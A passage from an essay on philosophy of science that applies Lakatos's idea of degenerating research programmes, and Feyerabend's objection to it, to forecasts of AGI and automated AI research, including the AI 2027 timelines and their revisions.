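The excuse is much easier to recognize when a defender classifies the same system in two incompatible ways. Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Someone who cites him to show that AGI came early can't also say that Astra falls short of AGI when asked why superintelligence didn't follow within weeks. Similarly, if Claude's share of Anthropic's research shows that the loop has started, slow progress at that share is evidence about how strong the loop is. Yudkowsky's threshold of true generality is more troubling, because he didn't say how to recognize it. His claim may still be true,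 but he can't expect credit for the fact that no one has refuted it.

### Feyerabend's objection

Even a fair condition leaves open how long defenders may wait for it to be met. Lakatos set no time limit, and his friend Paul Feyerabend thought this ruined the method. If scientists had to drop every degenerating programme, they would abandon some that would have recovered, but if they never had to drop one, Lakatos's standards would hardly differ from Feyerabend's slogan, "Anything goes".

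Lakatos replied that he was appraising research programmes, not giving advice, and that followers of a degenerating programme may carry on as long as they admit its failures. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and considers the problem still open.

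Lakatos had good reason to be lenient with degenerating programmes. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ was degenerating and that the hereditary explanation was doing better. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that children and grandchildren scored far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain such differences, and the environmental programme became the more successful of the two.

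Appraisal can guide how people divide money and attention even if it can't show that any one researcher should quit, which partly answers Feyerabend. A funder might reasonably support both Byrnes's work and measurements of AI's effect on research, and give more to the measurements because they will produce results sooner.

Defenders can also set the time limits that Lakatos left out. *AI 2027* has forecasts due in January, March and mid-2027, and Kokotajlo's newer estimate for the automated coder falls in 2028. But forecasters can postpone these dates, and if they do so by a year every year, the forecast is never tested. So far the AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. It moved its forecasts later during 2025, and then its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

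Nothing forces the group to give up if 2028 passes without an automated coder, as Feyerabend could still point out. But the group's old forecasts and gradings are public, so anyone deciding whether to fund it or follow its advice could see how often it had been wrong, and by how much.
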